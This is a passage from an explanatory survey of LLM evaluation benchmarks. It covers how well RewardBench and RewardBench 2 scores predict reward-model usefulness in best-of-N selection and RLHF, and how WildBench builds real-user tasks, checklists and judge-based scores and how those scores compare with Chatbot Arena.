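Other researchers built on RewardBench's prompts. RM-Bench varies the style and length of answers, ReWordBench adds typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench covers 23 languages. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) cites M-RewardBench as evidence of substantial gaps between languages.

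The format also spread to other media. Lin co-authored VL-RewardBench, which tests reward models on images and text. Developers of such models now report scores on it. *BaseReward* (2025), for example, reports results on both VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. *Omni-Reward* (2025) includes Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 human-labelled items across several media and uses free text to state the criterion for preferring one answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) addresses a related omission, that the better answer can depend on who is asking.

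### Does a high score predict a better model?

Lambert and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2024. Two studies that autumn gave answers that seem to conflict.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the "true" standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. A substitute's accuracy was how often it agreed with the standard on RewardBench's answer pairs. The team then used the substitute to improve a language model and measured what share of the possible improvement it achieved, as scored by the standard. They tested both *best-of-N* selection, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one, and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF that changes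 the language model's weights. Accuracy correlated with the share of improvement achieved at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged reward models by how people rated the language models trained with them. They took nine leading general-purpose reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard and had each one rank 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of rankings. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes on these and three unmodified Llama models. Five copies rated higher than the original, by 11 to 38 points, and four rated slightly lower. Among the nine reward models, those with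 higher RewardBench scores tended to produce lower-rated copies.

The group's own test, PPE, had a correlation of 77%. This comparison favors PPE somewhat, because its best predictor was agreement with earlier votes from the same website. The two winning reward models also came from a project that included four of the study's authors, although the voting was blind.

The two findings are compatible because a test can separate bad reward models from good ones even if it cannot rank the good ones. Wen and colleagues corrupted labels to create reward models of widely varying quality, while Frick and colleagues compared only strong models.

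Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted results better than its average score did, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to suggest leaderboards designed to find shortcomings.

There is also a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, looked at *reward variance*, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers a particular language model is likely to give. If one reward model scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50 and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1, both have the same accuracy, but the first gives training much less to work with. The team proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion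 to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

All else equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. In a simplified setting, where each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one. Variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another, and leaderboards that test reward models in isolation cannot detect this.

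### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) responded with a harder test and their own measurements of what its scores predict. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, gathered through the WildChat project, which makes leaks like the Magpie one less likely. In five of the test's six sections, covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and focus, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

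The sixth section, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. This section considers the size of score differences, which the original benchmark ignored.

Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Much of the drop could come from the format. A reward model that wins 90% of individual pairings would beat three wrong answers about 73% of the time (0.9³) if the pairings were independent. Leaked items do not appear to have been the main source of Skywork's strength, since on the new prompts the original version of its 27B reward model scored 75.8 and version 0.2 scored 75.3.

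RewardBench 2 scores are a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven established tests, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. The answers came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models too often got most of their 16 attempts right. The correlation may be lower for those stronger models, which developers most want to improve.

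RLHF results were much harder to predict. The team ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models used | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the Tulu family, with matching training prompts | 76.2–85.9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones from the Tulu family | 21.9–67.9 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
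| 3 built on Llama 8B Instruct | 88.6–89.3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 from the Tulu family, trained only on Skywork's data | 87.1–88.3 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

Both benchmarks identify the poor reward models. The nine in the first row differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the assistants trained with them performed almost equally well. The three reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores barely improved the assistant, although they were the best of the 17 at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues attribute this to *lineage*, since these three came from a different post-trained model than the assistant did. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top-scoring one.

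RewardBench 2 does not solve this problem. Across the 17 reward models, its scores correlate at 0.97 with those of the original, so it ranks them in nearly the same way. Its advantages are that it uses new prompts and leaves the top models more room to improve.

Both versions of RewardBench remain in use in 2026. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the original as the most widely used test of reward models, but close to saturation and biased towards models trained on GPT-4's preferences. It still reports RewardBench scores, as does *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026). Researchers now usually add other tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five, including RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, which focuses on factual and logical correctness. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) proposes head-to-head contests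 between reward models instead of fixed test sets.

Researchers are also starting to use RewardBench 2 to develop LLM judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 500 of the benchmark's items to refine the guidance given to judges, and tested them on the remaining 1,263 items outside the Ties section.

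## WildBench and testing models on real users' tasks

Unlike RewardBench, which tests the models that grade answers, WildBench tests the assistants that write them. By 2024 developers had several automated tests in which an LLM judge graded an assistant's answers. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) objected that the questions in these tests did not resemble what people ask in practice. AlpacaEval's 805 questions include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. Over half of the questions seek information, while 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. Arena-Hard's 500 questions do come from real users, those of the voting website Chatbot Arena, but more than 57% concern coding and debugging.

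### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

The team started with WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, and conversations of more than five turns, which tend to cover several topics. They kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user would have too much influence, and discarded requests that closely resembled others in meaning.

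WildBench also excludes non-English and toxic conversations. A high score is therefore no evidence of a model's ability in other languages or, unlike a high just-eval score, of its safety.

Next, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rated the difficulty of each remaining task on a five-point scale. The team dropped the tasks that all three models rated easy or very easy, and sampled 1,500 of the rest in roughly WildChat's original mix of topics. Human reviewers then removed nonsensical requests, using GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted, leaving 1,024 tasks. The mix of topics is therefore close to real use, but the tasks are deliberately harder.

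In one WildBench task, the user asks for the complete file structure of a realistic business simulation game that runs in a terminal. Requests average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval and 406 in Arena-Hard. Some tasks begin partway through a conversation, and prompts average about 3,400 characters when the conversation history is included.

To limit leakage, the WildChat team agreed to keep the chosen conversations out of its public dataset, so developers who train on WildChat should not accidentally train on the test. The WildBench prompts can still leak through other sources, such as Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which adopted the benchmark in 2025 and shows them in full.

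### Checklists and the two scores

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each task, and people reviewed the checklists. One user asked for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, trade, development and the role of young people. The user also wanted plenty of factual data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for this task covers each of these demands and adds a question about clear and logical structure, which the user had not mentioned.

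The judge, GPT-4 Turbo in the original study, receives the conversation, the answer and the checklist, but no reference answer, so its assessment of the essay's data depends on its own knowledge. It writes an analysis before giving its verdict, which lets a person check the reasoning, an idea the team credits to just-eval. The checklist only guides the judge, and no formula converts satisfied items into points.

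*WB-Score* grades one answer at a time from 1 to 10. A 5 or 6 means a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or missing information, and a 7 or 8 means a good answer that could be better. The team then rescales the average grade:

WB-Score = (average grade − 5) × 2

A model with grades of 8, 6 and 4 on three tasks averages 6, so its score is 2. The leaderboard multiplies this by ten and displays 20. A model that averages below 5 gets a negative score.

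*WB-Reward* compares the model's answer with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat, three baseline models of different strength. The model gets +1 for a much better answer, +0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, −0.5 for a slightly worse one and −1 for a much worse one. If its G20 essay is slightly worse than GPT-4 Turbo's, slightly better than Haiku's and much better than Llama's, the rewards are −0.5, +0.5 and +1, which average 0.33.

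LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so WB-Reward corrects for length. If the winner is only slightly better and its answer is more than 500 characters longer, the result becomes a tie. If the model's essay were 700 characters longer than Haiku's, the +0.5 would become 0 and the average would fall to 0.17. The score against Llama would stay the same at any length, because the judge rated the model's essay much better than Llama's.

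WB-Score has no such correction, but it costs about $5 and takes about ten minutes per model, while WB-Reward costs three to four times as much.

### Agreement with human votes

To validate the scores, the team compared them with Chatbot Arena's ratings for difficult English prompts as of May 2024. The table gives the correlations for the top six models and for all 14 models that had results on every test.

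| Test | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, no length correction | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| WB-Reward, 500-character rule | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.865 | 0.952 |

The paper's headline correlations of 0.98 and 0.95 come from the top six models. Lin and his colleagues focus on these because new models will mostly compete with the leaders, which is sensible, but six is a very small sample. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.955 across six models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.995, which includes the figures for all three rival measures. Across all 14 models, WB-Reward still has the highest correlation, but both versions of AlpacaEval 2 have slightly higher correlations than WB-Score.

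The evidence for the checklists is also thin. In the team's ablation, WB-Score's correlation with the human ratings across all models was 0.905 without checklists and 0.925 with them. But the paper's main results give 0.940 for what should be the same measure with checklists. This unexplained difference of 0.015 is nearly as large as the 0.020 improvement from adding checklists. The length rule made even less difference, as the table shows.

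Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers of proprietary models tend to get higher ratings there, and that a developer's best rating appears to rise with the number of models it releases. If some of that advantage is unrelated to model quality, a test that closely matches the ratings will reproduce that bias.

### An 8B model against a 70B model

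The best argument for WildBench is a case in which its ranking differed from AlpacaEval's. Researchers had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct further with SimPO, a preference-training method that, unlike DPO, needs no reference model. The resulting model outscored Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times its size, by 44.7 to 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but trailed it by 53.9 to 60.4 on WildBench.

The September 2024 leaderboard shows where it fell behind. Every model scored lower on that edition than in June (Llama-3-70B-Instruct dropped from 60.4 to 47.8), so the September scores should be compared only with one another.

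| Model | Information | Creative | Reasoning and planning | Coding | Mathematics and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with SimPO | 47.9 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 31.8 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 52.3 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 42.1 |

The gap is about 4 points on information and creative tasks, 13 on coding and 18 on mathematics. AlpacaEval has few coding or mathematics tasks, so it would miss most of the small model's weakness. But the small model trails in every category, so the choice of tasks alone can't explain its win on AlpacaEval. Lin and colleagues also blame AlpacaEval's judging prompt, and its easier questions may have helped the small model. The case is a reason for developers of training methods not to rely on a single leaderboard.

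### Who uses it, and with what changes

In March 2025 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) made WildBench the dialogue test in *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a public leaderboard built from five existing benchmarks. For simplicity, Stanford CRFM uses WB-Score, on 1,000 of the 1,024 tasks. It averages grades from three judges (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), partly to dilute any bias a judge has towards similar models. WildBench's original team had recommended a single judge to save money, after finding that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large produced nearly the same ranking as judges. In HELM's first results, DeepSeek v3 ranked first of 22 models on WildBench, which self-preference can't explain because none of the judges comes from DeepSeek.

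HELM also maps grades of 1 to 10 onto a scale from 0 to 1. An average grade of 6 becomes 0.56 on HELM and 20 on AI2's own leaderboard, so a WildBench score is hard to interpret without knowing the scale and judge used.

Some developers report WildBench scores for new models. In *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral reports 68.5 for its 14B model, against 63.2 for Google's Gemma 3 12B and 66.3 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. Researchers also use the benchmark to evaluate training methods. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from users' expressions of dissatisfaction, reports 59.27 for a tuned 14B model, almost equal to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (59.30) and well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (54.70).

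Length may have contributed to that result. The 14B model's answers averaged 4,275 characters, compared with 3,724 for GPT-4o and 2,912 for Claude. The 14B model ranked below the other two models on the leaderboard's Elo rating, which combines both WildBench metrics with earlier Chatbot Arena ratings. Some of its score probably reflects real ability, since the underlying Qwen2.5 model is newer than the other two. But WB-Score, the metric HELM chose, does not discount long answers.

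The WildBench team had argued that length bias was not a serious problem. Llama-2-70B-chat and Llama-3-70B-Instruct write answers of almost equal length, yet ranked 33rd and 5th of 40, and the small Yi-1.5-6B ranked 29th with some of the longest answers. These examples show that length alone is not enough for a high rank, but they don't rule out that it helps.

### How reliable are the judges?

Raghavendra and colleagues found that an LLM judge can prefer a well-presented answer to a correct one. Later studies offer some reassurance about WildBench's judging, but none is conclusive.

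*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) graded three fine-tuned versions of the chatbot Vicuna with the judges from MT-Bench and WildBench. The MT-Bench judge gave them 30.5, 31.1 and 27.1, and the WildBench judge gave them 4.6, 4.8 and 0.1. Both judges ranked the versions in the same order, with the third clearly last.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) examined whether models that write good answers are also good judges. It ranked 15 models in both roles, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard. The two rankings correlated at 0.939 on WildBench's tasks, compared with 0.971 on Arena-Hard and 0.839 on AlpacaEval. This supports using a strong model as the judge, but only if GPT-4o's preferences are sound.

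In *PRBench* (2025), another benchmark, experts wrote criteria for professional tasks, and both experts and models marked whether answers met them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.589 between two experts. Agreement with the experts was 0.603 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So a good model can apply a clear yes-or-no criterion about as consistently as an expert. WildBench's grading is looser because the judge gives a single overall grade informed by the checklist.

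*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses WildBench's checklists in the stricter way. Three newer judges mark every item as satisfied or not, and the majority decides. This makes it easier to see why an answer lost points, but an answer can satisfy every item and still be poor in a way the checklist doesn't cover.

### An aging test and its successors

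*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the test allows in practice. By the classification in Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* entry, which covers 71 models, WildBench is not saturated. That label depends on which models are compared, and a judge from 2024 may still be unable to tell apart two excellent answers from much newer models.

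The team originally planned to refresh the tasks regularly. It released one version in March 2024 and a second in May, and the leaderboard on AI2's *WildBench* page still uses the second. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards have accepted no new evaluations since June 1, 2026. Developers can still run WildBench themselves, but its user requests are more than two years old.

Newer benchmarks extend the idea of testing on real requests to work that chatbots seldom did in 2024. *K-Bench* (2026) uses requests that scientists made to AI agents. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) models its tasks on how people use assistants that can call other software. These users combine several instructions, leave part of their intent unstated and change direction midway. It finds that models struggle with all three behaviors, even though they can operate the tools.

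*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) raises a more basic objection. WildBench takes its requests from real users, but models write the checklists, so the checklists reflect a model's reading of the task. The study's own benchmark, ExpectBench, instead extracts users' expectations from the follow-up messages in which they react to an answer. In the G20 example, the user might have cared far more about the poetry than about the logical structure that the models added to the checklist.
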